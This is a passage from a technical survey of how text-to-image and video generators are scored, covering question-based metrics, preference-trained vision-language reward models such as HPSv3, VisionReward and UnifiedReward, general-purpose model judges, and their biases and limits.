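Critics of splitting the prompt point out that a language model can write bad questions. When Ramos and colleagues used DSG's tuple step in their own method, 47% of captions with a negation produced no tuples. On Winoground, the two captions of an example often led to much the same questions. When the language model wrote the questions directly from the caption, the Winoground result rose from 44.8% to 65.8%. Templates avoid the problem, but only for a benchmark whose prompts also come from templates.

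Some parts of a prompt can't be settled by asking a question. Cho and colleagues found that people disagreed about whether a picture was "highly detailed". A picture can also include every part of the prompt and still be wrong. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) examined prompts with figurative language, which a generator may draw literally. Many of its 200 images got the top score from a TIFA-like method, while a score that accounted for each element's role still varied widely. To catch this kind of error, someone has to write a question about the role.

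*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) posed a broader challenge by testing whether scorers rank images in the expected order of error. TIFA, DSG and similar methods did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on errors that generators make naturally. *GenAI-Bench* partly supports this finding. Using DSG to choose one of nine Stable Diffusion XL images raised the average human rating by 0.09, compared with 0.07 for CLIPScore and 0.26 for VQAScore. The criticism therefore applies more to methods that split prompts into separate questions, with the answering models of that time, than to asking questions in general.

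### Wrong answers

Asking good questions helps only if the model answers them correctly. In Cho and colleagues' tests, PaLI matched human answers on 83.6% of questions about colour, 67.4% about counts, 21.1% about style and 13.7% about written text. Its mistakes tended to raise the generator's score. Stable Diffusion 2.1 satisfied 80.5% of the questions by PaLI's answers, but only 59.1% by people's. PaLI still ranked the three generators in the test in much the same order as people did. VQAScore has similar weaknesses. *GenAI-Bench* lists large counts, small details and ambiguous wording. *FineGRAIN* (2025) found that VQAScore, with 0.9 as the pass mark, agreed with people on 84% of images when the prompt tested colours and under 30% when it tested written text. The pass mark may explain part of this, since a scorer can rank images well and still have the wrong cut-off.

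Hu and colleagues replied to this objection by having people answer TIFA's questions too. With the best answering model, fewer than 25% of the wrong answers were the model's mistakes, and the rest reflected real faults in the pictures. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because as generators make fewer mistakes, the answering model's errors make up a larger share of the wrong answers. The better defence is that answering models have also improved and developers can check one against another. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports Soft-TIFA results from Qwen3-VL-8B alongside results from an unrelated VLM that answers the same questions. DEPICT needs such a check more than most methods, because it compares two answers from the same model, and a mistake that appears in both looks like agreement.

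### Beauty and artifacts

Lin and colleagues say that VQAScore does not measure aesthetics. If a prompt asks for three apples and a blue bowl, a dull, badly lit picture of them can get full marks. Defenders think it is sensible to judge the two qualities separately. Kamath and colleagues, for example, asked their annotators about image quality in a separate question so that it would not affect their judgment of how well the image matched the prompt. A developer who wants to measure both prompt match and image quality can add a preference-trained scorer or use a system such as DynEval, which assesses them together.

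Asking a VLM about quality may not work as well. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a VLM's ratings with people's on four criteria. The VLM agreed with people most on relevance to the prompt. On artifacts, it agreed with people less than they agreed with one another, and it was too lenient about unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects.

### Scores that stop telling generators apart

Strong generators now get similar scores on the older benchmarks. *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) reports VQAScores on GenAI-Bench for two new systems and one earlier rival. All three got 0.88 or 0.89 on basic prompts and 0.72 or 0.73 on advanced ones, compared with 0.83 and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion XL. The scores still separate old generators from new ones, but a difference of 0.01 between two new ones means little.

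Harder prompts restore some of the range in scores. On GenEval 2, the generator in *UniEvo-VL* (2026) scored 79.3 out of 100 on Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean but only 35.5 on its geometric mean. Even the lower figure probably overstates the share of fully correct images. In Kamath and colleagues' own comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a geometric mean of 44.6, but people found only 31.0% of its images fully correct.

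## The case for training a vision-language model on human preferences

Question-based scorers check whether a picture matches its prompt but give little weight to how good it looks. CLIP-based scorers learned what people like, but they use small encoders and were trained on images from old generators. Developers who train a VLM on human preferences hope to combine both abilities in one model. They argue that because a VLM already relates the words of a prompt to regions of the picture, training it on enough human comparisons should make it a better general scorer than any fine-tuned CLIP.

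Ma and colleagues made this case most fully with HPSv3. They argued that earlier scorers were limited by narrow training data, the weak features of CLIP and BLIP, and a loss that treats every human label as equally reliable, and they changed all three in HPSv3.

### The data behind HPSv3

Their dataset, HPDv3, contains 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. Part of it extends the HPSv2 dataset by running the old prompts through newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Another part comes from the commercial generator Midjourney, whose users receive four images per prompt and mark the one they like best.

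The dataset's most unusual feature is its photographs. Earlier datasets had few or no good ones, so the best examples available for training a scorer came from early generators. Ma and colleagues collected about 5 million pictures from the internet in 12 categories and kept 57,759. They selected these with an aesthetic predictor they had trained on 20,000 images, because the public LAION predictor favoured oil paintings. A VLM wrote a caption for each picture, generators made new images from the captions, and annotators compared the results, with the photographs setting the upper end of the scale.

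Twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and annotators had to answer at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from these correctly before they could start. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Agreement averaged 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the HPSv2 dataset. The instructions told annotators to weigh detail, artistry and overall look as well as the match with the prompt, so the labels reflect appearance at least as much as accuracy. About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and the team did not record their cultural background.

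These careful votes make up less than half of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs: 652,000 came from the new annotation, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from the HPSv2 dataset, 150,000 from Midjourney choices and 120,000 from ImageReward. From the new annotation, the team kept only pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95, but this number depends on the annotators' measured ability and not on how the votes split. Ma and colleagues' guide to the released files gives a sample record with a confidence above 0.9999, although 7 of the 19 annotators preferred the other image.

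### A score with a spread

HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. It shrinks images to about 448 by 448 pixels, four times as many pixels as the smaller CLIP models take. Ma and colleagues trained all of the VLM's weights on 48 A800 GPUs, a far larger training run than PickScore's.

An ordinary score head returns one number per image. HPSv3's returns two, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss treats the score as a random draw from the Gaussian distribution they describe. The probability that people prefer the first image is then the average of the Bradley-Terry formula over all possible draws:

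P = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), with r₁ drawn from N(μ₁, σ₁) and r₂ from N(μ₂, σ₂).

Suppose the two means are 1 apart. If both standard deviations are 0, the ordinary formula gives P = 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73. If both are 1, the difference r₁ − r₂ is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41. A draw one standard deviation above the mean gives a difference of 2.41 and a probability of 0.92, while a draw one standard deviation below gives −0.41 and 0.40. The low draw lowers the average more than the high draw raises it, because the curve flattens as P approaches 1. Averaged over all draws, P is about 0.68.

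The wider spread raises the usual logarithmic loss from 0.31 to 0.39 if people chose the first image, and lowers it from 1.31 to 1.12 if they chose the second. With the means fixed, the wider spread lowers the average loss when more than about 30% of the labels on similar pairs go against the model's ranking. A scorer without σ can represent the same uncertainty only by moving the two scores closer together, which also changes how each image compares with all the others.

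The spread is used only in training, since the published code takes the mean as the score. Ma and colleagues tested its benefit over the ordinary loss on four test sets. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and by less than a point on the other three.

### Is it the model or the data?

HPSv3 beat the CLIP-based scorers on most of the preference tests its developers ran. That result alone does not show that the VLM is responsible, because HPSv3 was also trained on more and newer data. Ma and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the effect of the VLM from that of the data.

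One experiment varied the model under fixed training conditions. On HPDv3's test pairs, CLIP-H reached 63.5%, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version 76.9%. The smaller VLM did slightly worse than CLIP on the three older test sets, so using a VLM does not guarantee a better scorer. The other experiment kept the 7-billion-parameter VLM and varied the training data. Trained only on the HPSv2 dataset, the model reached 66.6% on HPDv3's test pairs. Trained only on Pick-a-Pic, it reached 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs, about the same as the CLIP-based PickScore.

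The large VLM gained very little over CLIP from the old data, and CLIP gained little from the new data. The improvement appeared only when the team trained the VLM on the new data, which fits the claim that a strong model needs enough comparisons. However, the CLIP result may be too low. CLIP-H scored only 63.9% on Pick-a-Pic in this experiment, although the training mix included 350,000 pairs from that dataset. Training settings chosen for a VLM may not have suited CLIP.

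A newer VLM does not necessarily help either. In *HPSv3++* (2026), an extension of HPSv3, replacing Qwen2-VL with Qwen3-VL raised accuracy on HPDv3 only from 76.9% to 77.6% and lowered it on images from a recent generator. *DiT-Reward* (2026) adds a score head to the image generator itself instead of using a VLM backbone, on the view that the features a generator uses to draw a picture are also useful for judging one.

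### VisionReward: a weighted checklist

HPSv3's single number gives no reason for a low score. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, wanted a score that a developer could take apart, so they trained a VLM to fill in a checklist for images or video. The method has three steps:

1. Annotators grade each image on 18 points, such as sharpness, lighting and hands, and the team converts every grade into yes-or-no answers. For sharpness, the questions ask whether the image is very clear, whether it is clear, whether it avoids being blurry, and whether it avoids being completely blurry. An image graded "clear" gets no, yes, yes, yes.
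2. The team fine-tunes CogVLM2, an open VLM, to give these answers. There are 61 questions for images and 64 for video.
3. Logistic regression on preference pairs finds a weight for each question. The score is the sum of the weights of all questions with the answer "yes".

Suppose, with invented weights, that image A gets 0.4 for sharpness, which image B lacks, and B gets 0.9 for well-drawn hands, which A lacks. B leads by 0.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the developer can see that B is favored because of its hands.

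The annotators gave about 5 million answers on 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, and agreed with one another 89% of the time. After balancing the yes and no answers, the team fine-tuned the VLM on only about 187,000 answers. The last step, fitting the weights, needs very little preference data. Weights fitted on 200 pairs predicted 77.6% of choices on HPSv2's test set. With 4,000 pairs they predicted 81.3%, and 8,000 pairs brought no further gain. Fine-tuning the VLM mattered more. On questions about image quality, VisionReward matched the annotators' answers 81.1% of the time, compared with 62.7% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

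The checklist is less transparent than it looks. Many of the answers are correlated, and the regression gave some questions negative weights, meaning a better answer would have lowered the score. Xu and colleagues set these weights to zero and refitted until the result was stable, so a question with zero weight may still matter to people. For images, the checklist also doesn't cover how well the image matches the prompt, which VQAScore measures instead.

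Separate scores for each dimension are useful when choosing training examples for a generator. When training a video generator, Xu and colleagues kept only pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other in every dimension. Choosing pairs by total score had lowered the generator's prompt-match score from 1.733 to 1.697, while the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. VisionReward produced these scores, so the comparison shows only that the stricter rule works better by VisionReward's own measure.

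Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) object in *SoliReward* that a sum of yes-or-no answers can take only certain values. The four questions on whether a video matches its prompt are steps on one scale, so consistent answers give only five possible scores. In their test of prompt match, VisionReward ranked only 30.75% of video pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because so many pairs tied.

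### VideoAlign: separate scores for video

A video can look good in every frame and still move badly. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 12 generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and paired them into 182,000 comparisons. For each pair, professional annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on each of three criteria: visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. The paper's model, called both VideoAlign and VideoReward, is a Qwen2-VL with 2 billion parameters that takes in two frames per second.

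The same annotators also rated every video from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could test a model trained on ratings against one trained on comparisons. The model trained on comparisons did better at every training set size. Two videos with the same rating can still differ in ways that people notice when they see them together.

Ties needed a change to the loss. A model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators considered equal. Liu and colleagues used a version with a constant θ, which they set to 5. For scores a and b, the probability that people prefer the first video is

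P = e^a / (e^a + θe^b),

and the formula for the second video swaps a and b. What remains is the probability of a tie. If the scores are equal, each video wins with probability 1/6, and the tie has probability 2/3. If the first video leads by 2, it wins with probability 0.60, the tie falls to 0.38, and the second video has about 0.03. Training on ties thus pulls the scores of equally good videos together.

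Liu and colleagues also found that changing the prompt could change scores that should not depend on it, such as a video's visual quality. This can happen when a score head produces all the scores from the last token, because that token comes after the prompt. They put special tokens for visual and motion quality between the video and the prompt, where the prompt cannot influence them, and put the token for how well the video matches the prompt at the end.

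Keeping the scores separate also shows trade-offs that an average would partly hide. Liu and colleagues steered a generator towards visual and motion quality, with no weight on prompt match. By VideoAlign's own scores, the new videos beat the originals 86% of the time on visual quality and 93% on motion, but only 27% on prompt match.

Lian and colleagues dispute that comparisons are the best kind of label. In their test, five people judging the same material agreed 77% of the time when they gave single videos a pass or fail on a definite point, such as whether a body was deformed, and 55% of the time when they compared two videos. A measure that corrects for chance agreement also favoured pass or fail. This is consistent with the findings of Liu and colleagues, who tested comparisons against five-point ratings. A yes-or-no judgment avoids the ambiguous middle ratings of such a scale, though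 it works better for judging deformed bodies than beauty. Pass-or-fail labels also let a developer pair a passing video with a failing one made for a different prompt, a comparison that ordinary preference data never includes.

### LLaVA-Reward: a second look at the picture

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, wanted a small scorer that was quick to adapt. Their scorer, LLaVA-Reward, uses Phi-3.5-vision, a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters, but generates no text. It takes the image and prompt without instructions on how to rate them. A score head then computes the score from the VLM's hidden state, its internal vector at the last token.

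Zhou and colleagues thought that a plain score head would make too little use of the image, because visual tokens have less influence in the later layers of a language model. Their head therefore combines the final hidden state with the visual tokens from before they entered the language model. Compared with a plain head, it raised accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2% on pairs that tested image safety and from 87.3% to 91.1% on artifacts, but lowered accuracy on prompt match from 68.2% to 66.1%.

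The VLM stays frozen, and each quality gets its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can swap in. Zhou and colleagues turned ImageReward's human ratings into pairs for prompt match, artifacts and overall ranking, and used about 8,100 images labelled safe or unsafe for safety. They also added 70,000 harder examples for prompt match by pairing an image with the most similar wrong prompt, or a prompt with the most similar wrong image. Training the whole language model instead of an adapter lowered accuracy on artifacts by almost 5 points and more than doubled the training time. HPSv3's developers trained every weight, but they had many times more data.

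LLaVA-Reward is a second test of what the VLM contributes, since it learned mostly from the same ratings as the BLIP-based ImageReward. On artifacts, with ties left out, it scored 91.2% and ImageReward 81.8%. On prompt match, a version trained without the 70,000 extra examples scored 65.0%, and ImageReward 64.7%. The VLM was much better at noticing artifacts but hardly better at judging prompt match, although understanding the prompt is supposed to be its main advantage. Preference ratings may be a poor way to teach that skill, and Su and colleagues found that training on them can damage it.

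| Scorer | VLM | Human labels | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.52 million pairs | Score head with a mean and a spread |
| VisionReward | CogVLM2 | 5 million yes-or-no answers; 44,000 image pairs and 1,795 video pairs for the weights | Weighted checklist |
| VideoAlign | Qwen2-VL-2B | 182,000 video pairs, each judged on three points | One special token for each point |
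| LLaVA-Reward | Phi-3.5-vision | ImageReward ratings turned into pairs; 8,100 safety labels | Hidden state and visual tokens, with one adapter for each quality |

### Does a score head waste the model's language?

A VLM learned most of what it knows by predicting words. Critics of the score head think it is wasteful to replace that ability with a new output trained from scratch. *RewardDance* (2025) instead trains a VLM to answer "yes" or "no" to whether one image is better than another, and to give its reasons, on the grounds that VLMs already do this kind of task. Developers can also check the reasons.

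Defenders of the score head reply that a continuous score is easier to train on. A VLM that writes its verdict has only a few ratings to choose from, so it often gives two images of similar quality the same one. Zhou and colleagues report that ImageGuard, a VLM that writes out its safety judgments, rated both images equally in every pair of one safety test. A score head almost never produces a tie, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies directly to its output, so it can learn even from pairs with a small difference in quality, and no one has to label each image with a rating. Score heads are also faster. LLaVA-Reward took 0.35 seconds per evaluation, while two VLMs that write out a rationale took 4.3 and 7.0 seconds.

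This reply applies to written ratings but not to the answer probability, which is also continuous. RewardDance uses the probability of "yes" as the reward when it trains a generator, and leaves out the reasons to save time. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small VLM on the same preference pairs, one through the probability of "yes" and the other through a score head. The first copy kept more of its visual skill, but its preference accuracy was about 2 points lower.

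Part of that gap may come from the loss, which puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted preference can't rise above 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73, even for a pair on which everyone agrees. The difference between two scores from a score head has no such limit. Rescaling the probabilities in the loss might close some of the gap without giving up the visual skill.

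Developers still use both designs. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces the part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that predicts words with a linear score head, to judge whether objects are in the right positions. A single number may be enough explanation for such a narrow question. *WeLM-Image* (2026), which presents a general image generator, rejects a single score for prompt match because it is opaque. It uses four separate VLM scorers, for prompt match, aesthetics, written text and naturalness. The prompt-match scorer works through a list of criteria. One of the scorers compares images in pairs, and it was trained on the visual evidence for each verdict as well as the verdict itself.

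## The case for one model that scores, compares and explains

*WeLM-Image* needs four trained scorers to judge one generator's images. Other researchers want a single VLM that can rate an image, compare two, do the same for video, and write out its reasons. A VLM can switch between these tasks because it takes its instructions as text.

Some developers build such a model by fine-tuning an open VLM on many kinds of human judgment, as with UnifiedReward. Others write a detailed prompt for a general-purpose VLM, often a proprietary one such as Gemini or GPT, and use it as a judge without further training.

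### Four tasks in one model

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, argued that learning one visual judging task improves a model's performance on others. A model that learns to check a text answer against a photograph should get better at checking a generated image against its prompt, and one that judges images well should also judge video frames well. They therefore trained a single model, UnifiedReward, to judge generated images, generated videos, text answers about images and text answers about videos.

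The team combined existing datasets into about 236,000 pointwise and pairwise examples, without collecting new labels. In a pointwise example the model rates one item, and in a pairwise example it picks the better of two.

| Task | Pointwise examples | Pairwise examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 32,700 | 36,000 |
| Generated videos | 56,600 | 10,000 |
| Text answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
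| Text answers about videos | 34,000 | 17,000 |

The instruction in each example tells the model what kind of reply to give. For a pair, the reply is always "image X is better than image Y". For a single item, the team kept each dataset's own scale and wording, so the model learned several rating styles. In EvalMuse, for example, replies give a score from 1 to 5 and list which prompt elements appear in the picture. The model also learned to write justifications from the datasets that include them. UnifiedReward generates its score as part of its text, without a score head.

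The team tested it on human preference pairs from GenAI Arena, a platform for comparing generators. Papers call this test GenAI-Bench, but it is unrelated to the VQAScore team's benchmark of the same name. Before training, the underlying VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, picked the preferred image in 53.2% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Training on the image-generation examples alone raised this to 64.0%, and training on all four tasks raised it to 70.9%. A model trained only to judge text answers about images still reached 61.8% on generated images.

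Wang and colleagues tested whether the mixed model did better only because it had trained for longer. They repeated the image-generation examples until both models had taken the same number of training steps, and the single-task model still reached only 65.0%. This rules out longer training as the explanation, but the mixed model also had more distinct examples, and the control doesn't separate that advantage from any benefit of learning the tasks together. Adding data for some tasks can also lower accuracy on another. When they held the video-generation data at 10,000 examples and raised the other three tasks from 10,000 to 30,000 each, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%. The choice of VLM mattered about as much as the mixture, with UnifiedReward reaching 76.0% on images when built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

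### From verdicts to training pairs

A model that can both rate and compare can also prepare training data for a generator. Wang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. The generator makes ten images for a prompt.
2. UnifiedReward compares them in five pairs. The winners go on a "chosen" list and the losers on a "rejected" list.
3. UnifiedReward rates all ten separately. The highest-rated winner and the lowest-rated loser become the training pair.

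The ratings correct for chance pairings in step 2. If two excellent images are paired, one of them goes on the rejected list, but its high rating keeps it from being the final reject. If two poor images are paired, the winner's low rating keeps it from being the final choice.

The generator then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen image more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the generator. This procedure raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion XL's images from 57.8 to 68.3. The average reached 62.9 with comparisons only, 60.9 with ratings only, and 59.1 with preferences from GPT-4o. The team otherwise measured the gain only with two scorers of the same generation as PickScore, and did not report a vote by people.

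### Reasoning before the verdict

UnifiedReward gives at most brief reasons for its judgments. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward-Think, a successor trained to reason at length before judging. To compare two images, it rates each out of 10 on dimensions such as semantic consistency, aesthetics and authenticity, comments on each rating, adds up the ratings, and picks the image with the higher total.

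Few examples of such reasoning existed, and having people write them would have been expensive. The team worked around this in three stages:

1. **Cold start.** GPT-4o supplied reasoning for 5,000 examples of generated images, and the model learned to imitate it. The team used only reasoning that ended in the correct verdict.
2. **Rejection sampling.** The model reasoned about a much larger set of pairs from all four tasks. The team kept the answers with correct verdicts and fine-tuned the model on them.
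3. **Reinforcement learning.** The pairs that the model had judged wrongly went into training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The model wrote eight answers for each pair, and each answer earned one point for the correct format and one for the correct verdict.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers have the correct format and two name the right image, those two earn 2 points and the others 1, so the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answers get (2 − 1.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get about −0.6 and become less likely. If all eight were correct, every answer would match the average and the model would learn nothing from them, so the team saved this stage for the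 hard pairs.

The table gives preference accuracy after each stage, leaving out pairs that people called ties. The VideoAlign team built the second video test, VideoGen-RewardBench. The last column shows accuracy at judging text answers about images.

| Model | Images (GenAI Arena) | Videos (GenAI Arena) | Videos (VideoGen-RewardBench) | Answers about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9% | 77.2% | 79.3% | 67.5% |
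| After cold start | 68.6% | 75.3% | 76.8% | 66.9% |
| After rejection sampling | 72.0% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 72.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 82.3% | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| The same model, giving only its verdict | 71.9% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 73.1% |
| UnifiedReward with reinforcement learning but no reasoning | 71.3% | 78.4% | 79.5% | 69.0% |

Learning to reason helped most with text answers about images (6.3 points) and least with generated images (1.6 points) and the second set of videos (1.2 points). Imitating GPT-4o made the model worse on every test until the later stages reversed the decline. The finished model lost only 0.6 or 0.7 points when it skipped the reasoning and output its judgment directly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has internalized the reasoning. The small loss also means that a developer who needs a fast score can do without the written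 reasons.

### Criteria that change with the prompt

UnifiedReward-Think applies much the same checklist to every prompt. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) argue that different prompts need different criteria. A scene from a story should show how its characters relate, while a video of a fight should show believable contact. Their model, UnifiedReward-Flex, starts from three fixed headings, which for images are semantic alignment, visual quality and aesthetics. It writes its own points under each and adds a heading when the prompt needs one. For the prompt "a child healing a wounded kirin" (a kirin is a creature from East Asian myth), it added "Narrative & Interaction" to check that the picture shows an act of healing. It picks a winner under each heading and then an overall winner.

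To train the model, the team had GPT-5.2 write 90,000 evaluations of image and video pairs for it to imitate. The model then evaluated further pairs twice each, and DPO trained it to favour one evaluation over the other. If only one matched the human label, that one was preferred. If both did, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning, and people checked the choice. The rule for two correct evaluations raised accuracy on the GenAI Arena images from 72.0% to 73.4%, and on the videos from 80.6% to 82.5%.

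A drawback of flexible criteria is that the model also decides how much each one counts. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a camera that stays still. The first video tilts and pans and scores 1 on that point, while the second scores 9. The model still favours the first on semantic alignment because its pouring water looks more real. A developer can read about this trade-off but has no setting to change it.

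Two other systems from 2026 write down the weights or fix the criteria in advance. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a model that writes a rubric for the prompt and the two images, with a weight for each dimension, and then scores both images against it in the same reply. *WeLM-Image* writes its rubrics from the prompt alone, before the generator has made any images, so every image for that prompt is judged by the same criteria. UnifiedReward-Flex can't guarantee this, since it may add a heading for one pair and not the next. When it supplies the reward for a generator, its team therefore counts wins under the three fixed headings separately from overall wins.

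### General-purpose models as judges

Developers who don't want to train a scorer can prompt an existing VLM. Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, set out an early recipe. The judge receives the image, the prompt and written instructions, and it has to write a rationale before it gives any score. It rates semantic consistency, which covers the match with the prompt, and perceptual quality, which covers naturalness and artifacts. Each rating can have several sub-scores from 0 to 10. For perceptual quality the judge receives only the image, so that the prompt does not confuse it. The overall score is

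O = √( lowest consistency sub-score × lowest quality sub-score ).

If an image gets 9 for its match with the prompt, 8 for naturalness and 5 for freedom from artifacts, the overall score is √(9 × 5) ≈ 6.7. The formula uses the lowest sub-score for prompt match and the lowest for image quality, so that high scores elsewhere cannot hide a serious fault. An image that doesn't match its prompt at all scores 0 overall, whatever its quality.

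Ku and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 29 image models on seven tasks. Across all seven, GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, close to the 0.45 between human raters. The correlation for LLaVA, an open model, was only 0.09. On text-to-image generation, GPT-4o agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other on semantic consistency (0.50 for both), but less well on perceptual quality (0.25 against 0.36). Adding a worked example to the instructions, which often helps language models, cut GPT-4o's correlation on quality across the seven tasks from 0.34 to 0.12. The judges were also weaker on image editing.

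Newer judging prompts leave less to the model's discretion. The one in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), which supplies the reward for training a generator, defines 0 as complete failure, 6 as a normal pass, and 9 or 10 as exceptional accuracy. The judge must answer "N/A" for any quality that the prompt doesn't call for, and must treat words inside the picture as content, never as instructions. *Lens* (2026) drops the scale and the rationale. It gives GPT-4.1-mini one criterion at a time and tells it to return only 1 or 0 and not to explain.

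### Checking listed points

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniGenBench, a benchmark that keeps the yes-or-no verdicts but adds a reason for each. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five "testpoints", such as the number of objects, a facial expression, a negation or a piece of written text. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and described how each testpoint applies to them. It also judges the images. Given an image, its prompt and the descriptions, it returns 0 or 1 for each testpoint with a short justification.

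The testpoints belong to 27 narrow skills, which the benchmark groups under 10 broad ones. A generator's score on a narrow skill is the share of that skill's testpoints it passes, and its score on a broad skill is the average over the narrow skills within it. Scoring skills separately shows differences that a single total would hide. The open generator Qwen-Image, for instance, passed 99% of testpoints on colour and 28% on negation.

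To check the judge, five people assessed 400 of the same testpoints. Gemini agreed with the majority 83% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. Agreement was highest on style (90%) and lowest (79%) on logical reasoning and on prompts that combine several concepts, which are among the skills that best separate strong generators from weak ones. A small gap at the top of the ranking, such as 92.5 for GPT-4o's image generator against 91.7 for Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, is therefore weak evidence of which is better. Changing the judge shifted FLUX.1-dev's score by more than that, from 61.3 with Gemini to 59.4 in the UnifiedReward-Flex paper, which used an evaluator based on Qwen3-VL-32B.

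### Do the reasons explain the verdicts?

A model's written reasons are useful for checking its verdict only if they led to that verdict. The reinforcement learning used to train UnifiedReward-Think doesn't test this, because the reward depends only on the format and the final verdict, not on the reasoning in between. Wang and colleagues reply that the model has to add up its ratings, so a correct verdict should come from coherent reasoning.

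The addition makes the verdict depend on the ratings, but it doesn't ensure that the ratings reflect the picture. One of the paper's examples compares two pictures of a boy eating ramen. The second loses points on all three dimensions, including authenticity, because of its close focus on the boy's face, even though the model also describes the picture as realistic. A model whose preference was fixed before it generated any text could produce the same explanation.

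Evidence from related tasks supports the worry. *AutoRubric* (2025) documents cases in which a model's reasoning about a visual maths problem leads to one answer and its final line gives another. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) points out that training can then reward a correct answer that the reasoning doesn't support, though it studied questions with checkable answers, and the problem may differ where there is no single right answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared training methods for models that judge how persuasive an image is. Rewarding only the final answer improved how well the rationales were grounded in the image by 6.1 percentage points on average, and training on written rationales improved it more. Grounding a rationale in the image was harder for the models than keeping it consistent with their decision.

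Some developers now check the reasoning as well as the verdict. In *RationalRewards* (2026), a VLM receives the human preference as a hint and writes a detailed comparison of the two images. The same VLM then has to recover the preference from the comparison alone. This removes comparisons that don't support the preference, but it can't catch a false description that happens to support the correct verdict, and the hint can lead the VLM to write such descriptions. The DPO stage of UnifiedReward-Flex is a better test, because GPT-5.2 ranks two evaluations with the same correct verdict by their reasoning, and people check the ranking. Training on these rankings raised accuracy, so the quality of the reasoning probably has some influence on the verdict.

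### The order of the images

When a model compares two images, its choice can depend on which one comes first. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested this by swapping the order of pairs of edited images. Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of the pairs, compared with 10.5% when it judged them again in the original order. Choosing at random would reverse about half. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), judges of edited videos tended to favour whichever video came first. Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts agreed 83% to 87% of the time when it repeated the test in the same order, so a judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still have this bias.

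Specialised training doesn't remove order bias. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this bias as the gap between how often a model picks the first item and how often it picks the second. With two trials per pair, the gap was 24.9 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 43.9 for UnifiedReward 3.0 and 48.2 for its reasoning version, which means the reasoning version picked the item in one position about 74% of the time. The items were text answers about videos, so the bias on generated images may be larger or smaller.

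The usual remedy is to judge each pair several times in random order and take the majority verdict. With eight trials, the gap for the reasoning version fell to 35.9 points. A stricter rule accepts a winner only if it wins in both orders, which leaves many pairs without a verdict. *MEDit-Bench* averages the results of the two orders instead.

UnifiedReward can also avoid order bias by rating each item separately. In the test by Wei and colleagues, its separate ratings were right on 54.5% of pairs, and eight rounds of comparison were right on 54.0%. Both figures are close to chance, so the test is weak evidence about which mode is better on easier material.

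### Tied scores

Defenders of score heads point out that separate written ratings often tie. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". One image got the arrangement right and the other didn't, but Qwen3-VL, rating them by the VIEScore method, gave both 0.848. The VIEScore formula returns about this value for sub-scores of 9 and 8 (√72 ≈ 8.49, or 0.849 on a scale from 0 to 1). If all the sub-scores lie between 7 and 10, as they often will for a good generator, the formula can return only ten different values.

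People sometimes judge a pair to be tied, and the models handle these cases poorly. On the GenAI Arena images, UnifiedReward's accuracy drops from 70.9% to 54.8% when tied pairs are included. UnifiedReward-Think never predicts a tie, because its training data contained no ties.

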